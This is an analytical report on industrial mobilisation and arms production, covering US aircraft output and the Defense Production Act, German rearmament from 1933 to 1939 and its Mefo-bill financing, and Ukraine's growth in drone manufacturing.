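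The firms and Congress were arguing about profits and taxes. Since 1939 the law had limited profits on military aircraft to 12 per cent of cost, and on 28 June 1940 Congress cut the limit to 8 per cent. Manufacturers replied that they could not estimate their costs, because wages and material prices were likely to rise and they had never mass-produced the new types.

They also objected to tax rules that made a firm take 16 to 20 years to write off a new factory against its profits. A company that spent $10 million on a plant could deduct about $500,000 a year over 20 years. If the emergency ended after five years, the company would have deducted a quarter of the cost and would own a factory with no orders. The manufacturers wanted to deduct the whole cost within five years, or sooner if the emergency was shorter.

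Many Americans thought the industry was on strike against the government. The armed services were more sympathetic, because aircraft firms had little capital and had barely survived the previous decade. In early October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and allowed the five-year write-off. By 30 October the Air Corps had placed contracts for all 18,641 aircraft that Congress had authorised since June. The factories can't have changed much in those ten weeks, so the profit and tax terms were probably the main obstacle to signing contracts.

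Manufacturers could still make some progress that summer, because in mid-August the War Department let them buy jigs, dies, machine tools and materials before signing contracts. These purchases cost more than the new buildings.

### Who paid for the plants

Officials had hoped private investors would pay for most of the new factories, but many companies and banks thought the risk too high even with the new tax rules. A firm that wanted to own its plant could borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Alternatively, a firm could build with borrowed money, and the government would repay the full cost in five annual instalments and then normally take ownership.

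More often, the government used the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the federal lender. The corporation paid for the land, building and machinery and leased the plant to a manufacturer, which hired the workers and ran it. The armed forces bought the output under a separate contract. If orders stopped, the government would be left with the empty factory.

By February 1941 federal spending on new aircraft plants was almost ten times private spending. The government provided 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in American aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Of the spending the Army Air Forces oversaw, 61 per cent went on machinery and 35 per cent on buildings.

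Paying for the plants also let the government choose where they went. The War Department wanted them at least 200 miles from the country's borders. Manufacturers preferred to stay near their existing workers and suppliers, so the department got the locations it wanted only where it was willing to pay.

In July 1940 Congress allowed the Army to negotiate weapons contracts without competitive bids. Many were cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, in which the government repays a firm's allowable costs and adds a fee agreed in advance. If the estimate is $100 million and the fee is $6 million, the government pays $136 million if the work ends up costing $130 million, and $86 million if it costs $80 million. The firm can't lose money on a new design, but it has little reason to cut costs. Congress had banned an older type of contract in which the fee rose with the cost, so firms gained nothing by overspending.

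### Compulsory orders and the end of car production

Until September 1940 a company could refuse a military order. In June Knudsen asked Ford to build Rolls-Royce's Merlin engine, but Henry Ford would not produce engines for Britain, so Knudsen went to Packard instead. That September's draft law let the President place compulsory orders and seize a plant whose owners refused them.

The government seldom seized plants, and seizure had mixed results. In June 1941 the Army took over North American's well-run plant at Inglewood, California, to end a strike, and production soon resumed. In April 1942 the Navy seized Brewster Aeronautical because the company was producing so little. The military couldn't supply the managers Brewster needed, so the company stayed in trouble under new management, and the Navy cancelled its contract in 1944.

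Car production was a bigger problem than outright refusal. The car industry estimated that in 1939 it used 18 per cent of the country's steel, 14 per cent of its copper and 10 per cent of its aluminium. When car sales boomed in 1941, the industry outbid weapons makers for metals. In May the government ordered car makers to cut production by 20 per cent from August, measured against the 12 months before the cut. They used the months before August to stockpile steel and build as many cars as they could, which also raised the baseline for the cut.

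Knudsen had a reason to move slowly. The armed forces had not yet placed enough orders to employ everyone who would lose work if car production stopped suddenly, and skilled workers might have scattered. After Pearl Harbor, the War Production Board, the new agency in charge of the industrial effort, banned production of cars and light trucks from the end of January 1942. The ban applied to every car maker at once, so none would lose sales to rivals by converting to war production.

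### The Controlled Materials Plan

At first, officials directed materials mainly through priority ratings, codes on orders that showed suppliers which customers to serve first. The ratings ranked orders but did not limit their number. Officials gave high ratings to more and more orders, until there was not enough metal even for those at the top. They then created still higher ratings, which pushed earlier urgent orders down the list.

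Ratings also did not keep the supply of a weapon's parts in balance. A shipyard might get all its steel plate while the firm making its valves got no copper. Because the slowest input limits output, the extra plate would not produce more ships. In mid-1942 the Board tried having each large manufacturer apply directly for its materials, but officials then found it hard to tell which finished weapons the metal would go into.

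The Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942, and it took full effect in July 1943. The plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Almost every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so controlling them was enough to limit total production.

A bomber programme shows how an allocation worked (the numbers are invented). The manufacturer plans to build 100 bombers in a quarter and lists the metal needed for each one, including the metal its suppliers will use. The War Department adds this to the needs of its other programmes and submits a claim. The Navy, the shipbuilding authorities and the civilian supply office submit theirs. The Board compares the total claims with what the mills can produce and gives the War Department 80 per cent of its claim.

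The department then has to choose which programmes to cut. If it cuts the bomber programme to 80 aircraft, the manufacturer receives an allotment of metal for 80, keeps its own share and passes the rest to its suppliers. Each supplier quotes the allotment when ordering from a mill. Every supplier therefore gets metal for 80 bombers, and no metal is wasted on wings for aircraft that will have no engines.

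The plan required a lot of work from officials and fairly honest figures from firms, which had a strong incentive to ask for more than they needed. The output it added is hard to estimate because shortages would have eased somewhat anyway, as metal supplies were growing in 1943 and the government began to cut some programmes soon afterwards.

### Control of labour in Britain

Britain ran short of people sooner than the United States did and controlled them much more tightly. A law of May 1940 let the government direct anyone to any work. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour and a former trade union leader, at first used this power sparingly. From March 1941, workers in essential plants needed an official's permission to quit, and employers needed it to dismiss them. In return, employers had to guarantee a minimum wage and meet welfare standards. In December 1941, Parliament extended conscription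 to unmarried women in their twenties, who could choose industrial work.

From late 1942, Britain's War Cabinet allocated labour between the armed forces and industry, much as the American plan allocated metals. Germany had already rationed metals before the war. The United States never conscripted workers for industry. Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944, but Congress did not pass one. American officials relied instead on higher wages, restrictions on changing jobs and exemptions from the draft.

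### Command or profit

Historians still disagree about what produced the American output. Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) gives most of the credit to businessmen such as Knudsen and to private firms, which the government paid well and largely left alone. Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) emphasises public investment and government supervision, which he thinks business leaders played down after the war.

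The order of events supports Herman's view that command was not the main cause. The Air Corps got its contracts in October 1940 by offering better terms, more than a year before the ban on car production. By the end of 1942, before the Controlled Materials Plan took effect, the United States had built or started most of the plant it needed. Aircraft output in 1942 was about eight times the 1940 level.

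But private investors had declined to pay for most of those plants, and in 1941 car makers built more cars because they expected to profit. General Oliver Echols, one of the AAF's senior procurement officers, complained that the big car companies insisted on new government-funded facilities when smaller firms had idle facilities. Wilson's view also fits the behaviour of parts makers. Hamilton Standard told the Air Corps that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers, and officials often had to press established suppliers to accept competitors.

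The two views probably describe different stages. In 1940 the United States still had millions of unemployed people and many idle factories, so money could expand production without taking much from the rest of the economy. By 1942 weapons makers were competing with civilian industry and one another for the same metals, so offering more money mostly raised prices. Command powers were more useful then, but the government had plants to direct only because it had paid for them earlier.

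### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and it is still the main American law of this kind. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of the law's seven original parts expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property, control prices and wages, and settle labour disputes.

The remaining powers are broad. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the President can require firms to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Before using this power, he must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. The Act allows loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, though subsidies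 and purchases above $50 million to address a given shortage normally need an act of Congress. The Act also lets competing firms make voluntary agreements to help with national defence.

These Defense Production Act powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone advised that during a lapse, agencies can't sign new priority-rated contracts but can arguably keep placing orders under existing ones. Congress then extended most of the Act to 30 September 2026. A few provisions do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

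The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft, would extend the Defense Production Act powers to 11 December. The President signed the temporary funding and extensions act on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The government was still announcing new awards under the Defense Production Act in late October, so the extension very probably became law and the powers were very probably still in force in November. A House bill would renew them until 2031 but allow compulsory priorities only in declared emergencies and disasters.

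Recent presidents have used the Defense Production Act more to spend money than to compel firms. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it for munitions, but CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes an effort to have companies discuss supply problems under a voluntary agreement. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration has spent part of a $1 billion fund on a gas pipeline, power lines and coal plants. An administration can evidently interpret "national defense" broadly. For the fiscal year starting in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $30.4 billion under the Act, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

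### Ventilators in 2020

The Act's best-known recent use was for ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In mid-March 2020 General Motors began talking to Ventec, a small manufacturer that made at most a few hundred ventilators a month. On 27 March President Trump used the Act to order GM to give priority to federal ventilator contracts. On 8 April the government signed a contract for 30,000 ventilators, and the first ones left GM's plant in Kokomo, Indiana, about nine days later. The two companies completed the order around the end of August.

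Ford and GE Healthcare won a contract in mid-April for 50,000 ventilators of a simpler design. Ford made them near Ypsilanti, a few miles from Willow Run, and finished around the end of August, several weeks later than planned. Together, Ford and GM delivered about 80,000 ventilators in under five months.

The compulsory order probably did little to speed up GM, which had started work before Trump issued it. A finished design, federal money and suppliers willing to put ventilators first did more to get production started quickly. Ventilator production is a poor guide to weapons production because a ventilator contains no explosives and has only several hundred parts, compared with more than 137,000 in the patrol bomber of 1951.

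### Russia's laws of 2022

Russia made it much riskier for firms to refuse defence contracts. A law of July 2022 barred them from turning down state contracts for military operations abroad. It also let the government require night, weekend and holiday work at particular companies, and release stocks and production capacity held in reserve for war. In September, another law made managers liable to years in prison for refusing or breaking defence contracts. The government took these powers without declaring a general mobilisation of the economy.

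It's hard to say how much the laws themselves increased output. State-owned groups already controlled most of the Russian arms industry, and the government was also placing much larger orders and paying higher wages. The threat of prison may make managers take a contract more seriously, but it can also lead them to hide delays.

### American drones without mobilisation

The United States has tried to buy drones in large numbers through ordinary contracts. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. After the deadline passed in August 2025, the press reported deliveries in the hundreds.

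A larger programme, Drone Dominance, began that year with a budget of $1.1 billion. It orders drones from the winners of each of four rounds of competition, called Gauntlets. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands* gives a target of more than 200,000 drones by 2027, with the target price per drone falling from $5,000 to about $3,000. Officials said in June 2026 that they had ordered 30,000. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) found only 20,000 on the programme's public leaderboard, because one winner had not yet received a contract. The officials may have counted that contract in advance.

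The two accounts agree more closely on deliveries. Tech Times reports that Neros had shipped its full order of 2,400 drones, of which the Pentagon had accepted 1,040, and that nine other companies had shipped about 560 in total. That makes about 2,960, and MeriTalk's figures also add up to roughly 3,000. By June, manufacturers had therefore shipped about 15 per cent of the 20,000 drones on the leaderboard, and the military had accepted about 5 per cent.

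In September the Pentagon named the winners of the second round and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Even if the Pentagon signs all those orders and the companies fill them, the two rounds will supply less than half of the 200,000 drones planned, while Ukraine makes millions a year.

The Pentagon wants to spend far more. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance in the latest budget request, but Congress had not approved it by mid-November, and the administration's party was about to lose both chambers. Until Congress passes a full budget, the Pentagon works under temporary funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* summary says this money can't pay for new programmes, multiyear contracts or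 higher production rates unless the law makes an exception, so Congress can slow a production increase by delaying the budget, without voting against the increase itself.

Headline totals can also make American drone purchases look larger than they are. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that another programme delivered more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East in 2026. Over 24,000 of these were defences against drones, and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones.

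### Who can use these powers

American presidents can do some of this without a new vote, but each power depends on other people.

| Power | Legal position in the United States in late 2026 | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for plants | Congress must provide the money | Firms to build and run them |
| Priority orders | In force while the Defense Production Act lasts | Procurement officials and suppliers |
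| Rationing of materials | Also under the Act, if the President finds a serious shortage | A large staff, and firms that report their needs honestly |
| Seizure of plants | The general power to requisition expired in 1953, but draft law still covers firms that refuse certain military orders | Managers and workers at the plant |

Courts can stop a president who acts without legal authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and he returned them.

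A faction that controlled the presidency would start with an advantage, because thousands of officials and suppliers already routinely handle priority orders. It could send them new orders that looked much like the old ones. It would still need money from Congress for a large expansion, and many people outside the faction could see the sudden demand for motors, radios and explosives. Officials or firms that doubted the orders were legal could delay them or go to court.

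A private company has none of these powers. It can pay high prices, invest its own capital and sign long contracts, which together drove much of the build-up in 1940. It can't force a supplier to sell, and in a shortage suppliers would have to fill the government's priority orders before the company's. A small armed group could seize a factory, but it would still depend on the staff to run it and on suppliers it did not control.

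## Germany's rearmament from 1933 to 1939

The Nazi leadership took control of a state first and built most of its weapons afterwards. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, Germany had no air force, and its army had about 100,000 men, the most the Treaty of Versailles allowed. Nine days later, Hitler told his ministers that the next five years had to be devoted to rearmament and that they should judge every public job-creation scheme by whether it helped rearmament. Germany invaded Poland a little over six and a half years after he took office.

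### What Germany had in 1933

Germany had a great deal of idle labour and plant. *Bombers and Bread* (Chambon, 2026) reports that national income fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1932. About six million people had registered as unemployed, and one estimate that Chambon cites puts the true peak as high as eight million. The government could therefore expand arms production at first without taking many workers from other industries. *Machine Tools and Mass Production* (2016) puts German metalworking output in 1936 at 103 per cent of its 1929 level, so much of the growth until then probably used existing plant.

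Germany's airframe and engine makers employed only about 4,000 people in January 1933. The industry built 368 aircraft that year, none of them combat types. But firms such as Junkers, Heinkel and Dornier had capable designers and mainly lacked money and orders.

The army had also prepared in secret. In the 1920s it trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, where foreign inspectors could not see them. From 1926 it worked on plans for an army of 21 divisions by 1938, about twice the number the treaty allowed. The navy had its own hidden funds, which became a public scandal in 1927 when a film company it had secretly financed went bankrupt. This work gave Hitler's government trained officers and plans, but few weapons.

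### Spending and aircraft output

The spending figures in the table come from *Populo Spring 2019* (2019). The aircraft figures come from HyperWar Foundation's *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34*, which takes them from the postwar American bombing survey. The last column gives the doubling time, calculated by applying the doubling-time formula to each year's total and the previous year's.

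| Year | Military spending (billion Reichsmarks) | Share of national product | Aircraft built | Combat types | Doubling time of aircraft output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 1.9 | 3% | 368 | 0 | – |
| 1934 | 4.1 | 6% | 1,968 | 840 | 5 months |
| 1935 | 6.0 | 8% | 3,183 | 1,823 | 17 months |
| 1936 | 10.8 | 13% | 5,112 | 2,530 | 18 months |
| 1937 | 11.7 | 13% | 5,606 | 2,651 | 90 months |
| 1938 | 17.2 | 17% | 5,235 | 3,350 | output fell |
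| 1939 | 30.0 | 23% | 8,295 | 4,733 | 18 months |

Germany's military spending doubled about every 14 months from 1933 to 1936 and every 19 months from 1933 to 1938. British defence spending reached only 7.7 per cent of national income in the financial year 1938–39, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*. The German figures for 1939 include at least four months of war.

Historians have had to reconstruct German spending because the government hid so much of it, and their estimates differ. DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, puts the 1936 military budget at 11 per cent of GDP instead of 13. *The Scope of the German War Effort* (Nathan, 1944) reports that on the day Hitler invaded Poland, he boasted of having spent 90 billion Reichsmarks on war preparations since 1933. The table adds up to less than 82 billion even with the rest of 1939 included, so he was probably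 exaggerating to frighten Britain and France.

German aircraft output had a doubling time of five months in 1934, mostly because it started from a very low rate. It then doubled about every 17 or 18 months until 1936, compared with every ten months in the United States from 1940. The doubling time was 16 months when measured from 1933 to 1939, but 29 months when measured from 1934 to 1939.

German industry built roughly as many aircraft as the Air Ministry first planned. In July 1934 the ministry adopted a programme for 17,015 aircraft by the end of March 1938, at a cost of 10.5 billion Reichsmarks. More than 60 per cent were to be trainers and other non-combat types, because the new air force, the Luftwaffe, had to train its crews first. German plants built about 17,200 aircraft from January 1934 to the end of March 1938, assuming production was even through 1938. The match is only approximate,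 because by then the mix of aircraft types had changed and the ministry had raised its targets several times.

### Paying with Mefo bills

Rearmament on this scale broke the Treaty of Versailles, and an open budget would have revealed the violation. Hjalmar Schacht, president of Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, found a way to pay for weapons without recording the debt. In 1933 four large companies, including Krupp and Siemens, set up a shell company called Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Metallurgical Research Company), or Mefo. It was formally private, but the defence ministry and the Reichsbank each appointed one of its two directors.

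Suppose an engine maker delivered engines worth 10 million Reichsmarks to the Luftwaffe. It received a bill, Mefo's written promise to pay the 10 million in six months. The engine maker could keep the bill and earn interest, or sell it to a bank for slightly less than its face value and use the money for wages and materials. The bank could hold the bill as an investment or sell it to the Reichsbank in the last three months before it was due. Since the Reichsbank would always buy, banks could treat the bills as almost as safe as cash. After six months, Mefo could extend the bill instead of paying it, up to a total of five years. The published budget did not include a payment for the engines.

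Officials called this the "silent method". By 1938 about 12 billion Reichsmarks of Mefo bills were outstanding, equal to roughly a quarter of military spending from 1934 to 1938. Chambon shows the bills were especially important in the early years. Luftwaffe spending rose from 60 million Reichsmarks in 1932 to about 3 billion in 1936.

The bills delayed payment, but the spending still had to be financed from savings. Fremdling and Staeglin (2016), in *The impact of work creation, rearmament, public and private investment on production*, use a 1938 government report to trace much of the money. Public borrowing totalled about 7.5 billion Reichsmarks from 1933 to 1935, while private borrowers reduced their debts by about 2.5 billion. Most of the funds were private savings held by banks and insurance companies. The government also restrained wages and consumption, and capital controls stopped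 savers from moving their money abroad.

Idle capacity made this method safer at first, because extra spending put unemployed people to work and did little to raise prices. Economists disagree about how much of the recovery was due to rearmament. Fremdling and Staeglin estimate that rearmament and job-creation schemes together supported three to four million jobs in 1934 and 1935, while Albrecht Ritschl, an economic historian they criticise, thinks the economy would have recovered just as fast without Hitler. Chambon compared unemployment in districts that had aircraft suppliers in 1933 with unemployment elsewhere and, by rough extrapolation from that one industry, attributes about a third of the national fall in unemployment between 1932 and 1936 to military spending. The studies agree more closely that the idle capacity ran out around 1936.

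The Reichsbank stopped accepting new Mefo bills in 1938. In January 1939 Schacht and his fellow directors warned Hitler that military spending was endangering the currency, and Hitler dismissed Schacht.

### The seizure of Junkers

In 1933, Göring's new Air Ministry forced Hugo Junkers, who owned one of Germany's leading aircraft companies, to hand over his patents. That autumn, he signed over a majority of his shares under the threat of a treason trial. He died in February 1935, and the state bought his remaining shares from his widow. The ministry's motives are hard to separate, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, describes a mixture of personal, political and financial interests within the company and the ministry.

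The ministry then used the company to show how it wanted aircraft made. At Dessau, Junkers could build only 18 of its three-engine Ju 52 transports a year. In August 1933 Erhard Milch, a former airline director who ran the ministry under Göring, told the founder's son Klaus that he wanted 179 in 1934. The manager Heinrich Koppenberg reorganised production so that small firms made the parts under Junkers' supervision and only final assembly stayed at Dessau. Mass production began around the end of the year, about four months after Milch's order. A new American plant typically needed 18 months to deliver its first aircraft, but the Ju 52 was already in production, and many possible suppliers were short of work.

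Most firms did not need this treatment. In June 1933 the ministry sent an official, Albert Kesselring, who persuaded Ernst Heinkel to build a factory near Rostock for 3,000 workers. The prospect of large orders attracted other companies, and the ministry had them build successful designs under licence. The industry's workforce grew from about 4,000 in January 1933 to 59,600 in April 1935 and 204,100 in October 1938.

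The ministry had so much influence mainly because it was almost the only large customer, and it later used that position to demand lower costs. *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, by Budraß, Scherner and Streb, uses state auditors' reports on seven firms that made up about half the industry. It finds that the ministry replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones in 1937, which let a firm keep what it saved. In 1938, still years before Albert Speer's reforms, the ministry also made firms concentrate on fewer types of aircraft.

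In an exercise in late 1935, one favoured plant, the Arado works in Brandenburg, raised production from 20 to 120 aircraft a month in 18 weeks, doubling about every seven weeks. The factory nearly doubled in size and its workforce tripled. It still ran short of raw materials and machine tools, and output per worker suffered because many of the new workers lived in barracks. The whole industry could not have expanded at that rate, because every plant would have needed the same scarce tools.

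### Why output stalled in 1937 and 1938

German plants built slightly more aircraft in 1937 than in 1936, and fewer in 1938, largely because they were changing to new models. The 270 bombers delivered by the end of 1934 were Ju 52s and Dornier 11s, and the 99 single-seat fighters were biplanes. Everyone concerned knew these were obsolete. Wolfram von Richthofen, who ran aircraft development at the ministry, argued in August 1934 that mediocre aircraft immediately were better than none. Building them gave crews something to fly and gave factories practice in making aircraft in quantity.

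Milch resisted Hitler's demands to build even more of the old types because he expected to have to replace them soon. Modern bombers such as the Heinkel 111 and Dornier 17 were already in development, but squadrons did not get them in large numbers until 1937. The ministry kept the old types in production in the meantime so that factories would not close.

Engines caused much of the delay. Only Junkers had continued to develop aircraft engines throughout the 1920s. In September 1934 Richthofen asked manufacturers to cut the time for a new engine from five or six years to two, but they could not. Engine trouble also contributed to the failure of Germany's first four-engine bombers. The ministry ordered their development in May 1934 and wanted them ready for mass production by 1938, but it abandoned them after the air force's chief planner, Walther Wever, died in June 1936.

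The aircraft totals overstate the stall because they include trainers and other non-combat aircraft, whose output fell from 2,955 in 1937 to 1,885 in 1938, while output of combat types rose by about a quarter. The new aircraft were also more complicated. The industry's workforce grew by about 85 per cent between April 1936 and October 1938, but annual output was only 2 per cent higher in 1938 than in 1936. Much of the extra labour presumably went into retooling and the labour-intensive first units of new designs.

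Germany also faced shortages across the economy. It imported much of its iron ore, copper, rubber and oil, and had very little gold or foreign currency to pay for them. To earn more, it had to export manufactured goods, but these required the same steel and metalworkers as weapons. Schacht controlled imports and negotiated barter-like deals with trading partners. Germany chose not to devalue its currency, although devaluation might have helped exporters. *Populo Spring 2019* argues that slower rearmament would have left enough resources for exports to pay for imported raw materials, but that Hitler's government would not accept a slower pace.

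From early 1937 the government rationed steel, and the armed forces received much less than they had asked for. Skilled labour was also short by then. The government restricted metalworkers' freedom to change jobs, and in 1938 it gave itself the power to conscript workers for urgent projects. The annexation of Austria that year brought in gold, foreign currency and unemployed workers. The occupation of the Czech lands in March 1939 brought tanks and a large arms industry, so some of the weapons Germany used in 1939 and 1940 came from conquest.

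In October 1938, despite these problems, Göring announced a "gigantic programme", according to *Populo Spring 2019*. It implied an air force of about 20,000 aircraft, which would have taken nearly two and a half years to build at the 1939 rate of production, even if the Luftwaffe had neither lost nor retired any aircraft. Germany never had nearly enough steel or fuel for the programme.

### Control at home and readiness for war

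Hitler's government secured control of Germany in about 18 months, long before it had a modern armed force. In February 1933 Göring, who controlled the police in Prussia, the largest German state, enrolled about 50,000 men as auxiliary police, mostly from the Nazi militias. After the Reichstag fire that month, an emergency decree suspended civil liberties, and police and militiamen arrested thousands of Communists. In March the Reichstag voted to let the cabinet make laws without it. Militiamen surrounded the building during the vote, and the Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding. By mid-July the Nazi Party was the only legal party.

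That left the army and the SA, the larger Nazi militia, whose leaders wanted to take over the army's role. On 30 June 1934 the SS, a smaller militia that answered to Hitler, began killing the SA's leaders and other opponents. The army supplied weapons and transport. When President Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over his powers, and every soldier swore an oath of personal loyalty to Hitler.

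Hitler's takeover required almost no new weapons. The few hundred bombers and fighters that industry had delivered by the end of 1934 played no part. He relied on rifles, trucks and several hundred thousand people willing to use force for him, and on officers who chose not to stop him. Many officers wanted rearmament and saw the SA as a rival. The 18 months therefore measure how quickly a group can take over existing armed organisations, and are a poor guide to how long it would take to manufacture a replacement.

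Preparing for a major war took much longer. The government kept the Luftwaffe officially secret until March 1935, when it had about 2,500 aircraft, only 800 of them fit for combat. That month, Hitler falsely told the British foreign secretary that the Luftwaffe had already caught up with the Royal Air Force, to discourage other countries from intervening while Germany was weak. According to HyperWar Foundation figures, the Luftwaffe had 2,847 first-line aircraft in August 1938, excluding transports, and 3,609 when war began in September 1939.

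The regime's control at home made rearmament easier. Independent trade unions could no longer strike for higher wages, and newspapers could no longer expose secret military spending as they had in 1927. A manufacturer who resisted, as Junkers did, had no independent court to protect him. But this control did not make engines faster to develop or bring in foreign currency.

### How ready Germany was in 1939

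On mobilisation in 1939 the German army had about 100 divisions, up from ten in 1933. Most of them moved on foot and with horses. Only about 300 of the army's roughly 3,000 tanks were modern medium tanks, and it was short of ammunition after five weeks of fighting in Poland. It still defeated France in six weeks in 1940, so its readiness depended on the war it had to fight.

Few historians still think, as many once did, that Hitler deliberately planned for short wars, with plenty of weapons at the start and little capacity to replace them. Richard Overy has argued that Germany was preparing for a long, large war in the 1940s and that the war came too early. Scherner (2012), in *'Armament in depth' or 'armament in breadth'?*, supports the view that Germany was preparing for a longer war. Using newly found investment records, he shows that arms purchases stagnated from 1937 to 1939 while investment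 in munitions plants grew considerably. He calls this a "sustainable" strategy.

Tooze (2025), in *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?*, is more critical. He describes German rearmament as unbalanced and lacking strategic direction, and says it brought military leaders close to mutiny. These views are partly compatible, because a government can invest in plants for a long war and still lack the steel, fuel and foreign currency to run them. The pause in arms purchases may have been due to shortages as much as planning.

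Aircraft production after 1939 fits either account. Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2010), in *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, find that investment in aircraft capacity had already begun before the war, but output rose by only 38 per cent from 1939 to 1941, then more than tripled by 1944. Some delay was likely, since new plants in other countries took two years or more to reach full operation. But Britain was building about 1,500 aircraft a month in the third quarter of 1940, while Germany averaged 902 a month that year, even though Britain had spent a much smaller share of its income on defence before the war.

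## Ukraine's rise to millions of drones a year

When Russia invaded in February 2022, only seven Ukrainian drone makers had passed the trials that allowed them to sell to the state, according to LB.ua's *Fedorov calls making of 1m FPV drones realistic goal* (2024). In 2025 Ukrainian companies made at least four million drones. Most were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, usually into a target at short range.

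### Output by year

*Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press) gives the most widely used annual series and reports a deputy defence minister's plan for 7 million drones in 2026. In April 2026 the ministry spoke of more than 7 million, according to *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026).

| Year | Drones | Status of the figure | Doubling time from previous year |
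|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 to 5,000 | Rival counts of output | – |
| 2023 | about 800,000 | Reported output | Starting base too small |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | Reported output | 8 months |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | Reported output, a minimum | 14 months |
| 2026 | over 7 million | Plan | 15 months, if Ukraine meets it |

Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian companies produce 1.7 mln drones in 2024 against 1,200 in 2022* (2025) gives the lowest figure for 2022, 1,200 drones, citing a government report. Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine Now Set to Produce 4 Million Drones Annually* gives 3,000 to 5,000, from a study by the Kyiv School of Economics and Brave1, the state's defence-technology programme. With either figure, the doubling time for 2023 is less than two months, mostly because Ukraine had made so few drones before.

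The government report also gives lower figures for later years, 415,030 drones in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2024. It leaves out drones that companies made for charities, city councils and individual military units, which probably expla much of the gap. If they explain all of it, these buyers took nearly half of Ukraine's output in 2023 and less than a quarter in 2024. Other estimates for 2023 are 300,000 (the Kyiv School of Economics study) and 600,000 (Georgetown Security Studies Review). The 2023 total could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, so the eight-month doubling time is rough.

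Ukraine's drone output rose fivefold from 2023 to 2025, doubling about every ten months. American military aircraft production grew at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1944. Drones are far simpler than bombers, which seems to have helped mainly at the start. Ukraine went from a few thousand drones a year to several hundred thousand in about a year, while a new American aircraft plant typically needed 18 months to deliver its first aircraft.

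The number of drones grew faster than their value. According to *Game of drones*, a commentary from Warsaw's Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), Ukrainian drone makers' sales rose from 23.6 billion hryvnias in 2023 to 42.9 billion in 2024. Sales thus grew by a factor of 1.8, while the number of drones grew by a factor of 2.75. As with Germany's shift to fighters, counting units overstates the growth, because a larger share of the drones were cheap FPVs.

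The state bought 500 FPV drones in 2022 and about 100,000 in 2023, according to Ukrinform's *More than 300 thousand UAVs contracted last year under 'Army of Drones'* (2024). The armed forces received 3 million in 2025, almost two and a half times as many as the year before, according to *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025). This implies deliveries of about 1.2 million in 2024, although the defence minister at the time said that Ukraine had made over 1.5 million. Some drones may have gone to other buyers or reached the army the following year. The delivery figures imply that FPV supply doubled in about nine months, faster than total drone output.

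### Capacity claims and the count for 2026

In June 2025 President Zelensky said Ukraine could make about eight million unmanned systems a year but lacked the money to do so (Rozouvan, *Ukraine can manufacture eight million unmanned systems annually, says Zelensky*). Two days later his defence minister, Rustem Umerov, put capacity at four million drones a year (Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian manufacturers able to produce 4 million drones per year, Umerov says*, 2025). Umerov may have meant the number the ministry expected to buy, since he gave the same figure for deliveries that year.

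Other official claims are higher. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) gives a capacity of more than eight million FPVs, and Scroll.media's *Ukraine Can Produce 10 Million Drones Per Year* reports that a deputy defence minister claimed ten million for all types. The two figures are compatible because the first covers only FPVs. But both are claims about capacity, and officials were using such figures to ask allies for money.

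The figure of 20 million is a goal for 2027. In November 2026, the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, cited a Ukrainian forecast that Russia would use around 20 million drones the following year and said Ukraine had to match that number, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia plans to launch 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027*. That would require roughly doubling Ukraine's supply, which Ukraine plans to do, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes*.

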